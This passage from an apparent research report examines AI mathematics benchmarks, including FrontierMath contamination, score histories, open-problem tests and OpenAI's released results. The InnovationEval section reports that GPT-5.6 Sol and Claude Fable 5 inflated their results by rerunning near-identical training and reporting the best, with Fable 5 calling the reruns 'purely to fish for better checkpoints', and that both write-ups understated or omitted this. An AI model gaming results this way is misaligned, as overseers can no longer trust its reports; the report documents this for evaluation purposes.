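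If the two groups of Tier 4 problems were equally hard, though, chance would produce a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's, in either direction, only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems may therefore be easier, or may have contained fewer errors. If so, OpenAI's models could have a modest advantage on the other 28 that doesn't show up in the scores. A fairer check would include a model from Google or Anthropic. If that model also did two or three times as well on the held-out problems, the difference in difficulty would explain the gap. If its gap were much wider than that of OpenAI's models, that would suggest that access had helped OpenAI.

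In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the holdout set. Epoch AI notes that the difference isn't statistically significant. The holdout set has only 53 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +25 points, so the data are compatible with either no benefit or a large one.

Errors in the answer keys are better evidence of whether models memorised the problems. Epoch AI eventually corrected or removed 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and a model that had memorised the old keys could have got credit for wrong answers. GPT-5.4 Pro's overall score of 50% was below the 57% of problems that were sound. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that OpenAI's own testing found more errors than expected and that Epoch AI began its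 audit afterwards. A model trained on the keys would have tended to give the same answers. This evidence makes large-scale memorisation unlikely, but it doesn't rule out subtler uses of the problems, such as choosing between training methods.

### Safeguards and their cost in openness

Encrypting the answers, as First Proof did, is the easiest safeguard. It keeps them out of search engines and training data until the organisers release the decryption key. But the questions are still exposed. Encryption also stops protecting the answers once a tester gives them to a model judge, because the company that runs the judge receives them too.

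Under zero data retention, a company processes a prompt without storing it. OpenAI offers this to eligible customers who use GPT-6 Astra through its API. The tester has to trust the company, and requiring zero data retention can rule out important models. First Proof left ChatGPT 5.5 Pro out of its trial runs for this reason. Epoch AI has sometimes had to test models without this protection. It typed the Tier 4 problems into the ChatGPT website to test GPT-5.2 Pro because the API kept timing out, and it also tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy through their web apps. After those runs, the statements of the 20 held-out problems, but not their solutions, had passed through the servers of three AI companies.

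A tester can run an open-weight model without sending the problems to its developer. For data security, Epoch AI ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through another hosting company, Fireworks, after checking on public tests that the model did equally well there. But Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch AI scored the model on only 100 of the 290 problems, chosen at random, which made the result about 1.7 times as uncertain.

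With zero retention, the company also has no record to consult if people later argue about what a model received or how it reached an answer. The tester therefore needs to keep its own logs and, ideally, publish them after retiring the problems.

Private holdouts reduce openness the most. Outsiders can't look for wrong answer keys or ambiguous wording, which helps explain why FrontierMath's high error rate lasted until 2026. They also have to take the tester's word that the holdout problems are as hard as the others. Even an audit exposes the problems to some extent. According to 量子位, Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find suspicious problems before mathematicians checked them, which meant showing the problems to models from two companies.

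Single-use problems allow the most openness after the test, which makes them better than a permanent private set for convincing a sceptic that a particular result is real. First Proof publishes its questions, solutions, AI proofs and referees' reports, and anyone can dispute a verdict. However, every round needs new problems and a new panel of referees, and progress is harder to measure. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best system scored six out of ten in June. The best score in October was nine, but the problems and marking were different. A permanent private set is better for tracking a trend.

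### Leading scores since 2024

The table lists leading scores reported by Epoch AI or developers, and cites other sources only where they relay such a score. "Version 1" and "version 2" refer to FrontierMath before and after the corrections.

| Test | Date | Score | Model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, version 1 | November 2024 | Under 2% | Best of six models | Epoch AI |
| | December 2024 | About 25% | o3 | OpenAI, via Fortune |
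| | Early 2025 | 32% | o3-mini with Python | OpenAI |
| | October 2025 | 29% | GPT-5 | Epoch AI |
| | Late 2025 | 38% | Gemini 3 Pro | Epoch AI |
| | December 2025 | 40.3% | GPT-5.2 Thinking | OpenAI |
| | Early 2026 | 50% | GPT-5.4 Pro | Epoch AI |
| Tiers 1–3, version 2 | Mid-2026 | 87% | Claude Fable 5 | Epoch AI |
| Tier 4, version 1 | July 2025 | 6% | o4-mini | Epoch AI |
| | October 2025 | 13% | GPT-5 Pro | Epoch AI |
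| | Late 2025 | 19% | Gemini 3 Pro | Epoch AI |
| | January 2026 | 31% | GPT-5.2 Pro | Epoch AI |
| | Early 2026 | 38% | GPT-5.4 Pro | Epoch AI |
| Tier 4, version 2 | Mid-2026 | 88% | Claude Fable 5 | Epoch AI |
| | September 2026 | 97.6% | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Early 2025 | 13.4% | o3-mini, text questions only | Phan and colleagues |
| | July 2025 | 44.4% | Grok 4 Heavy, with tools | Cited by Wang, Zhang and colleagues |
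| | September 2026 | 65.0% | Claude Fable 5.1, with tools | OpenAI |

The December 2025 figure comes from SiliconANGLE (2025), which quotes OpenAI, and The Next Web (2026) reported GPT-6 Astra's score on 4 September.

Scores from developers and from Epoch AI aren't directly comparable. Epoch AI measured 29% for GPT-5 in October 2025, less than the 32% that OpenAI had reported months earlier for the much weaker o3-mini. Epoch AI lists three possible reasons why OpenAI's early figures were higher than its own: a stronger harness, more computation, and a different selection of problems (180 instead of 290). Epoch AI also raised its own token limit for all models in November 2025. GPT-5 had scored 25% with the original limit and 29% with the new one, which was ten times higher.

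Small differences on Tier 4 mean little, because version 2 has only 41 private problems. For example, 量子位 gives Claude Fable 5's score as 90.2% and OpenAI's comparison table gives it as 87.8%, a difference of one solved problem (37 instead of 36).

On 12 September, 量子位 reported Epoch AI's statement that AI has now solved every Tier 4 problem. The statement pools all runs of all models, so it does not show that any single model has scored 100%. GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved before, but its best published score is 40 out of 41. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that last problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to Pantone's own.

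The pooled count helps to show whether a model's score rose because it more reliably solved problems that some model had solved before, or because it solved new ones. When Tier 4 came out, models had solved three of its problems. The total reached nine out of 48 in October 2025, 17 in January 2026 and 20 a little later. Of the 15 problems GPT-5.2 Pro solved in its record run, 11 had been solved before and four were new. Reliability therefore accounted for much of that score, but models also kept solving new problems, even before the corrections.

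Humanity's Last Exam looks further from saturation, but errors in its questions and answer keys limit how high a model can score. The repairs by Zhai and colleagues suggest that about 26% of the text-only items needed a different question or answer. A model that answered everything correctly might score only about 74% on the original exam, or somewhat more if some of the altered items already had usable keys. Claude Fable 5.1's 65.0% may be fairly close to that limit. Two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored 63.8% and 63.6%. Scores would be expected to cluster like this near a limit, although similar training could also explain it. All three models used tools, so some of their answers may have come from pages that discuss the exam.

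### How long people expected the sets to last

AI solved FrontierMath problems much sooner than experts expected from how hard the problems looked. 量子位 reports that Terence Tao thought the hardest problems in Tiers 1 to 3 might remain unsolved by AI for several years. The best model solved 87% of the problems in those tiers less than two years after the benchmark's launch. When Epoch AI published sample problems from Tier 4, it warned that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades. AI solved the last problem in the tier 14 months later.

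People could also overreact to a good score. The LessWrong post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* recalls that o3's 25% shocked even Glazer, who expected the model to "crush" the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post concludes that Glazer and its writer had both read too much into the score, because o3-mini did about as well on FrontierMath but was poor at proofs.

Forecasts for the next few months did better. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a small prediction market, gave a 50% chance in autumn 2025 that the best score at the end of the year would be between 10% and 20%. The record at that point was 19%. But a related question listed on Manifold in December 2025 gave only a 55% chance that any model would pass 85% on FrontierMath before 2028. Claude Fable 5 passed 85% on the corrected version within about half a year. Another market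 overestimated the top FrontierMath score for 2025, putting it at 57.2, while OpenAI reported 40.3%.

#### The October 2025 estimate

Burnham's estimate that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach came from running models again and again. GPT-5 solved 29% of Tiers 1 to 3 in one run. The share of problems it had solved at least once rose as the number of runs doubled:

| Runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
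|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |

Each doubling added about one percentage point less than the one before, so Burnham expected the curve to level off below 50%. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, went from 27% in one run to 49% in 16 and seemed to have about six points left to gain. Burnham started from the 57% of problems that some model had already solved. Adding one point for more runs of GPT-5, six for ChatGPT Agent and, as a guess, six for all the other models brought the total to 70%.

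Epoch AI recognised that repeated failure can't prove that a model is unable to solve a problem. Suppose a solution has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of a complete solution is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, so it would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of success. GPT-5's 132 failed attempts at each of ten unsolved problems don't rule this out, since a model with these odds would fail all 132 attempts at a problem 88% of the time.

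The later scores don't refute the estimate, because it concerned the models of October 2025. Running GPT-5 many more times on the corrected problems would test the estimate directly. The same article cited a projection, from Epoch AI's report on AI in 2030, that a model would score 70% in the first half of 2026. The best published score on version 1 in early 2026 was 50%, and errors in the problems had probably put 70% out of reach. After Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* replaced the old problems on 12 June, the record rose to 87%. The projection was about right on timing, but only for the corrected problems.

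Burnham had expected that better reliability alone could produce most of the gain to 70%, since models had already solved 57% of the problems at least once. The share of problems solved at least once is a more useful basis for a forecast than an expert's sense of difficulty, because a model that solves a problem once in 32 attempts can already produce the ideas needed, even though it fails in most single runs.

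### Which part of the recipe to give up

Writing for Epoch AI in May 2026, Burnham argued that a designer who wants a reasoning test to last has to give up at least one feature of older tests and accept higher costs. Those features include a text-only format, easy marking, short tasks and human experts' lead over AI.

Problems that aren't limited to text can include tasks that depend on vision. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models scored about 40%, while informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. Such a test is still easy to mark, but it measures a skill quite different from research mathematics.

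Longer tasks are another option. Burnham suggests having a model play a card game such as Magic: The Gathering many times in a row to see whether it improves with practice, as people do. Another of Burnham's suggestions is to ask a model to write a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions for a computer) as efficient as the standard ones. But length alone offers limited protection against being solved quickly. On GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can keep track of a lot of information at once, earlier models had scored below 40%, and Claude Mythos reached 80%.

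If the designer gives up easy marking, people have to judge the results. Burnham recommends using systems in which people already judge one another's work, and asks whether an AI could win a best-paper award at a machine-learning conference or publish an article in a law review. First Proof follows this approach by borrowing the methods of journal refereeing. In its October results, the best system solved nine of the ten problems, so a test that is hard to mark isn't necessarily hard to pass.

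The remaining option is to set tasks that human experts can't do either, such as unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check. Optimisation tasks also qualify. The benchmark AlgoTune, for example, measures how much a model can speed up numerical software, so it has no perfect score. An organiser who chooses unsolved problems can't use commissioned ones, because the author of a commissioned problem knows the answer.

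Giving up easy marking is the most natural of these changes for commissioned problems, because referees can still compare a model's answer with the author's own proof. But referees have to spend time marking again for every new model.

### The case against worrying about saturation

Burnham and his colleague Tom Adamczewski said on Epoch AI's podcast that they don't regard fast saturation as a failure. Burnham argues that even a test that models pass completely on the day of its release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite result. Tier 4 was a success by this standard, because nobody knew in July 2025 whether models would soon solve research-level problems with short answers, and 14 months later the answer was clear.

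New tests are getting more expensive, and the podcast's host, Anson Ho, asked whether it makes sense to spend millions of dollars on one that lasts a year or two. Adamczewski replied that their value rises too, because knowing what AI can do matters more as it becomes more powerful. If models had saturated every test but one, that test would be extremely valuable. Burnham suggests comparing the cost with AI companies' revenue, which makes a few million dollars look small.

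They also point out that a carefully made test can stay hard even after a major advance in AI. GPQA predates today's reasoning models, but in Burnham's view models saturated it only in the winter of 2025. Some mathematics tests that had seemed hard stopped being hard as soon as OpenAI released o1. Burnham thinks GPQA lasted longer partly because of the effort that went into checking its questions.

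Ho's strongest objection was that if a test takes six months to build, models may pass it before it is ready, however much money its designers have. This happened to some extent with MirrorCode, Adamczewski's benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code. Many of the early tasks were too easy by the time of the podcast. Adamczewski guessed that AI tools roughly double the speed of such work, but admitted that people are bad at estimating this. Burnham suggests releasing a few of the hardest tasks early and changing course if models solve them.

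That remedy suits software better than commissioned mathematics. Burnham can ask a coding agent to try a new programming task in an afternoon, but a mathematician may need weeks to write one Tier 4 problem, and each early trial exposes the problem to another company. More mathematicians can work in parallel, but someone must still review all their problems. Burnham reviews every problem in his collection of unsolved problems himself, and he considers this a bottleneck.

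A saturated test still shows what models can do and can still distinguish between cheaper or older ones, but it can't show how fast the best models are improving. GPT-6 Astra's successor can solve at most one more Tier 4 problem, whether it is slightly or vastly better at mathematics.

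## Tests built on problems nobody has solved

An open problem has no known solution, so a test made of open problems has no answer key that could leak or contain errors. A correct answer also adds to mathematics. But failures are harder to interpret. When a model fails a commissioned problem, the author's proof shows that the problem was solvable, often in a few pages. An open problem may need ideas that nobody will have for decades, or may have no solution of the kind the test asks for.

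Checking answers is also harder, because no author has already worked through the argument. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, expects that if AI keeps improving, it will produce proofs faster than mathematicians can verify them. Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems already has dozens of AI-written proofs. For many of them, no expert has volunteered to check the argument, and some of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to do so. A test of this kind therefore needs a way to check answers without waiting for volunteers.

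### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI released 14 open problems in January 2026 and expanded the set to 50 in July. It developed the set separately from FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 4 and owns it outright. Mathematicians propose problems from their own areas, and an editorial board consisting of Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik reviews them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes four grades of significance:

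| Grade | What it means |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it |
| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy if this were their typical result |
| Major advance | A typical number theorist, say, would make time to understand the outline of a solution in number theory |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician would want to know about it, even outside their own area |

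For the January problems, contributors also guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need to work full time to have an even chance of solving one. The shortest guess was one to four weeks and the longest was three to ten years, although Epoch AI reports that many contributors thought their guesses might be no better than noise.

Every problem asks for something that is hard to find but that a program, called a verifier, can check. This excludes most of mathematics. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Romik gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are spread out. A disproof could qualify, because a program can check a counterexample, but a proof could not.

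Epoch AI runs leading models four times on each problem, with web search and up to a million tokens of output per run. It retires a problem once someone solves it, because later models could look up the solution. For this reason, it doesn't give models a percentage score. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. As Litt points out, nobody will know when models have solved everything that can be solved.

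Anyone can buy access to the verifiers, but so far only OpenAI has done so. This is less of a worry than OpenAI's access to the original FrontierMath solutions, because a verifier contains no answer to memorise. A company could use a verifier to search for a solution by checking which attempts work, but any solution it found would still be new.

### A matrix with 668 rows

One of the problems asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Here is one of order 4:

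```
 1  1  1  1
 1 -1  1 -1
 1  1 -1 -1
 1 -1 -1  1
```

If two rows agree in half of their positions, multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives zero. For the second and third rows, this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. A row multiplied by itself gives *n*, the number of columns. Both conditions fit into one equation,

*HH*ᵀ = *nI*,

where *H*ᵀ is the matrix with its rows and columns swapped, and *I* has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

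Apart from orders 1 and 2, the order has to be a multiple of 4. Mathematicians conjecture that every multiple of 4 works, and 668 was the smallest for which nobody had found an example. A simple verifier takes only a few lines:

```python
import numpy as np

def verify(H):
    H = np.array(H, dtype=int)
    return (H.shape == (668, 668)
            and (abs(H) == 1).all()
            and (H @ H.T == 668 * np.eye(668)).all())
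```

The verifier compares all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly. Finding the matrix is much harder, because there are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid. The verifier also catches near misses, since changing one sign in a correct matrix makes that row fail its comparison with all 667 others. But if no such matrix had existed, a model could never have passed, because the program can't assess an argument that the task is impossible.

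In August 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution and credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by AI, but said it would change this if the people turned out to have contributed much of the core mathematics. In a blog post, Nechita guessed that the recipe combined new ideas, a very strong model, a lot of computation, and a harness that kept improving a near-Hadamard matrix until it became exact. Epoch AI had warned in January that AI might solve some problems through massive computing power, with less mathematical insight than expected. The verifier checks only whether the matrix is correct, not how much of the work was insight and how much was search.

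Some verifiers provide only evidence that an answer is correct, not proof. One problem asks for a description of the symmetries of a number system called the 2-adic numbers. Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of ℚ₂* called the AI answers likely to be correct before anyone had established whether the models could prove them. HorizonMath, a similar test described in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026), asks for exact formulas for certain constants. It accepts a formula that matches up to 20 known digits and uses only permitted operations. To discourage models from fitting a formula to the digits, it shows them at most five.

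### Who solved it, and did it matter?

In March 2026, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.4 Pro to produce the first solution to one of Epoch AI's open problems. It came from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson about hypergraphs, which are collections of points with some subsets marked. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian and Larson had tried several times to solve it. Brian had wondered whether an approach like the AI's would work, but it had seemed hard to carry out. Other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, later solved the problem in Epoch AI's own harness.

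Brian planned to publish the solution, but in July Epoch AI removed the problem because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough. That may have been the right decision, but downgrading a problem after AI has solved it can make people suspect that the standard changed because AI met it. Grading problems in advance was supposed to prevent this.

Credit is just as hard to assign. A problem graded as a "major advance" asked for a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have the symmetry group M₂₃. A team that solved it with AI could not clearly separate the human and AI contributions, and Epoch AI at first counted the solution as human. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve alone, and relabelled several solutions. It suggests counting these as AI solutions when an analysis must class each one as either human or AI, so the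 number of problems "solved by AI" depends partly on this change of policy.

Epoch AI has also had to remove problems with unreliable verifiers. One of them, about recognising knots that a single crossing change can untie, was its example of a "breakthrough" in January. Since June, its website has no longer shown failed AI attempts, which makes it harder to see how rare the successes are.

### FrontierMath Erdős

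FrontierMath Erdős, released on 1 September 2026, reports failures. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 unsolved problems on the website. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom had previously criticised using the whole website as a benchmark, because many of its problems were obscure and could be solved with small changes to known methods. He estimated that, by August, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

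A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Unlike a custom verifier, Lean can check either a proof or a disproof, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. Fifty of the formal statements came from a public library maintained by Google DeepMind. Epoch AI had AI write the other 18, and Bloom checked that those statements matched the original problems.

Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It can use Lean, Python and 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, but has no internet access. A separate program checks that the submission proves exactly the original statement without adding any assumptions.

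At launch, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The 95% Wilson interval is about 1% to 10% for two successes in 68, and 0% to about 5% for none. These scores alone don't establish that Astra is better than the others, though it may well be.

#### Erdős's first serious problem

Astra also disproved the oldest conjecture in the set, which Erdős posed in 1931 at the age of 18. Take a set of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The powers of 2 have this property. For example, the subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8} have the 16 different sums from 0 to 15. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest number is only 7. Erdős asked whether the largest number, *N*, must always satisfy

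*N* ≥ *c* · 2ⁿ

for some fixed *c* > 0. Astra showed that it need not. However small a positive number ε one chooses, there are sets with *N* ≤ ε · 2ⁿ.

The disproof, a result on one of the most historic Erdős problems, counts as a failure in Astra's score because it cost $405, which was over the $300 limit. Epoch AI had run the test before OpenAI published Astra's prices, and had accidentally let the model spend too much. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score afterwards.

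Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets, and Astra solved five of the 68 in total. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in only one of three. It failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 others. These experiments cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. A single attempt therefore misses some problems the model can solve, but most of the set was beyond it at these budgets.

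The Lean requirement probably lowers scores as well. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier OpenAI proof about distances between points. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the written proof could cite.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, many of them in a single release by OpenAI. Those solutions may end up in the training data of future models. Epoch AI can exclude any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest, but that set will keep shrinking.

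### OpenProblemBench

In *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) use AI models to judge ordinary written solutions, so answers don't have to be written in Lean. They collected 82 open problems from the research literature, 46 in mathematics and 36 in physics. One is Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Each system had up to 12 hours per problem and no web access. Four AI models then judged each answer.

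GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 14.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 7.0%. The judges disagreed about Astra, crediting it with 15, 13, 9 and 9 solutions. More concerning, the judge from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, credited OpenAI's two models with 22 solutions and the five Chinese models with eight in total, while the three Chinese judges each credited those five models with 22 to 26. GPT-5.6 Sol may be better at spotting errors, or it may favour arguments like its own. Specialists would have to read the disputed solutions to find out.

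Astra ranked first under every judge, so its rank is more certain than its score. All four judges accepted its answer to a problem about Linus Pauling's estimate of the entropy of ice. The task was to determine whether, in networks of any size, the estimate's error disappears as each point gets more neighbours. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max proved that it does only for networks whose size was tied to the number of neighbours, while Astra's bound worked for any size.

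The judges also grade partial progress, which distinguishes between systems that rarely solve a problem. According to one judge, Qwen3.8-Max solved five problems both with and without web access, but the number on which it made substantial progress rose from 59 without access to 68 with it.

### OpenAI's 372 results

AI companies usually announce discoveries without running a fixed test. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten selected results. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent money on and failed to solve.

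OpenAI's 6 October release was much larger and more informative. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the 722 papers covered 372 results, and that OpenAI had given its unreleased model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases.

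The best of them were major results. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Another shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions.

In July, Romik predicted that for at least a year, AI breakthroughs would have fairly short proofs and would mostly be counterexamples or rare objects. The zeta paper is 199 pages long, and only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples. AI has therefore succeeded well beyond the kind of problem that Epoch AI's verifiers can check.

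Checking the release is a large job. About 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. The Lean statement of the zeta theorem is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so a specialist can quickly confirm that it matches the intended theorem. People have to check the other 58% of the results themselves. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research mathematics. The paper on equations depends on two other new results from the same release, so a reader has to check all three papers.

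### Tao's criticisms

Tao argues that most public evidence of AI's mathematical ability doesn't come from controlled conditions. Companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help, and how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that announcements rarely compare models on the same problems.

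| | OpenAI's October release | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | Total number of problems attempted | Result for every problem |
| Cost | Average for the results | Same limit for every attempt |
| Human help | Prompts published for ten results | None during an attempt |
| Earlier literature | Experts must assess each paper | No full solution known in advance |
| Comparison | One unreleased model | Five models at launch |

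A fixed test removes the problem of unreported failures if the tester publishes every result. OpenAI's figure of 4,000 is a big improvement on its August release because readers can use it to calculate a success rate. But that rate depends on which problems OpenAI chose, whereas the FrontierMath Erdős list was fixed before the models tried it.

The reported times and costs are also easy to misread because they leave out failed attempts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If failed attempts took about as long as successful ones, OpenAI used roughly 32 hours for each result (4,000/372 × 3). Astra's two official solutions on FrontierMath Erdős cost $218 and $247, but Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000 once failures are included.

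Running every model in the same harness without human input removes most of the doubt about whether people helped it. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This suggests little human guidance, but outsiders can read the prompts for only ten results and can't run the model themselves. An advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on closed models, and OpenAI declined. FrontierMath: Open Problems only partly avoids doubt about human help because anyone may solve a problem by any method, as the dispute over M₂₃ shows.

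No test procedure can guarantee that a solution doesn't rely on earlier literature. Adamczewski and Bloom use open problems so that there is no complete solution to copy, but a model may still succeed by making a small change to an old method that everyone had missed. Bloom wrote in July that AI's progress had so far come from existing ideas, often combined in creative ways. Specialists have to judge whether a particular solution goes further, and this may take them years.

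### How a low score fits with hundreds of discoveries

The number of discoveries depends on both the success rate and the number of problems tried. A system that solves 3% of important open problems would solve about two of 68 but 120 of 4,000. OpenAI's 372 results are 9.3% of the problems it tried, and the full solutions alone are about 6%. Both figures fall inside the 1% to 10% interval for Astra's score on FrontierMath Erdős, so the two sets of results don't conflict, even without accounting for the differences between them.

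Those differences should make Astra's score lower. Bloom chose some of the hardest and most studied Erdős problems, and a solution counted only if the model could formalise it for $300 or less. More than half of OpenAI's results had no complete Lean proof at release. OpenAI also used a newer model, the one it used for its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

Even if OpenAI's release had included all 17 of the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures solved by late October, it would have covered only a quarter of the FrontierMath set. For a mathematician with one particular problem, this kind of success rate is a more useful guide than the total number of problems solved. The total matters more for estimating how much new mathematics AI will produce, because a company can try thousands of problems and publish whatever works.

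## Whole research projects and forecasts of automated research

AI systems that prove new theorems are already doing part of a mathematician's job. The claim that they can do research, or soon will, needs four further premises:

1. The problems are a fair sample of what researchers do.
2. Success in mathematics carries over to other fields, including those that rely on experiments.
3. A system that can solve a problem can also choose one worth solving and judge whether its own results are any good.
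4. Running the system and checking its work are cheap enough for people to use it widely.

Each premise can be partly true. If AI could only solve well-posed problems, researchers would still work faster, but people would have to do the rest. Most of the direct evidence comes from AI research itself, because AI companies want to automate their own research and development (R&D). Forecasts of explosive progress often assume these companies will succeed and each generation of AI will then help build a better one.

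### How much of the job the problems cover

In Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), AI researchers told Epoch AI that engineering tasks looked easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Epoch AI has since divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated, on a scale of 0 to 5, how far current AI automates each one. Solving a precisely stated problem with a known answer can cover only a few of these tasks.

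Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with average scores of 65%. GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. The first score gives partial credit on a rubric, while the second counts problems solved. Partial credit usually raises a score, so the real gap is probably wider than it looks. A month later, Hong (2026) tested six newer or rival models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

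### Does success in mathematics carry over?

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, even in unrelated subjects. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations. AI companies may buy training data for many subjects separately, in which case a gain in mathematics would be weak evidence of progress in a field for which nobody has bought data. Or models may have a general ability, a bit like IQ in people, that helps with everything.

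Mathematics suits reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers and works best when a program can check them at once. In biology, a result may take weeks and still be ambiguous. Some skills do transfer to unfamiliar tasks. For example, models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret and that they are unlikely to have practised, though these puzzles presumably have definite answers too.

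The three main tests of whole research projects cover only computational research, so whether success carries over to experimental science is still largely untested.

### Matching a human invention

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an AI agent can invent a training method as good as one that people recently invented. Owen and Bye (2026) describe its first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), improves a language model after its initial training by having the model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, implement them, run the experiments and write up the results.

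Epoch AI measured success as a share of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method:

(agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score).

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a method with 15% of the gain would score 51.5.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gain, but it made training much slower. The figure falls to 15% if we compare scores after similar amounts of time and leave out improvements that broke the rules. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol knew. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

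Both models then inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best ones. If the scores of ten equivalent runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best will on average be about 1.5 points above the typical run by chance alone. The models' reasoning showed that they understood this. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own reruns at all.

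Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so Epoch AI could test whether they could implement a known idea. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without naming it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. The difficulty was therefore in implementing the idea as well as having it.

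Fable 5 had solved 88% of FrontierMath's Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI R&D. This may exaggerate the contrast between the model's FrontierMath score and its research results, but it can't explain the weak result from Sol, an OpenAI model.

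InnovationEval has so far used only one human invention, and a published paper is a hard standard to meet because researchers mostly publish the ideas that worked. Many human researchers would also fail to match SDPO if given 3,000 hours of computing. Still, the result shows that neither model could produce such a method when asked.

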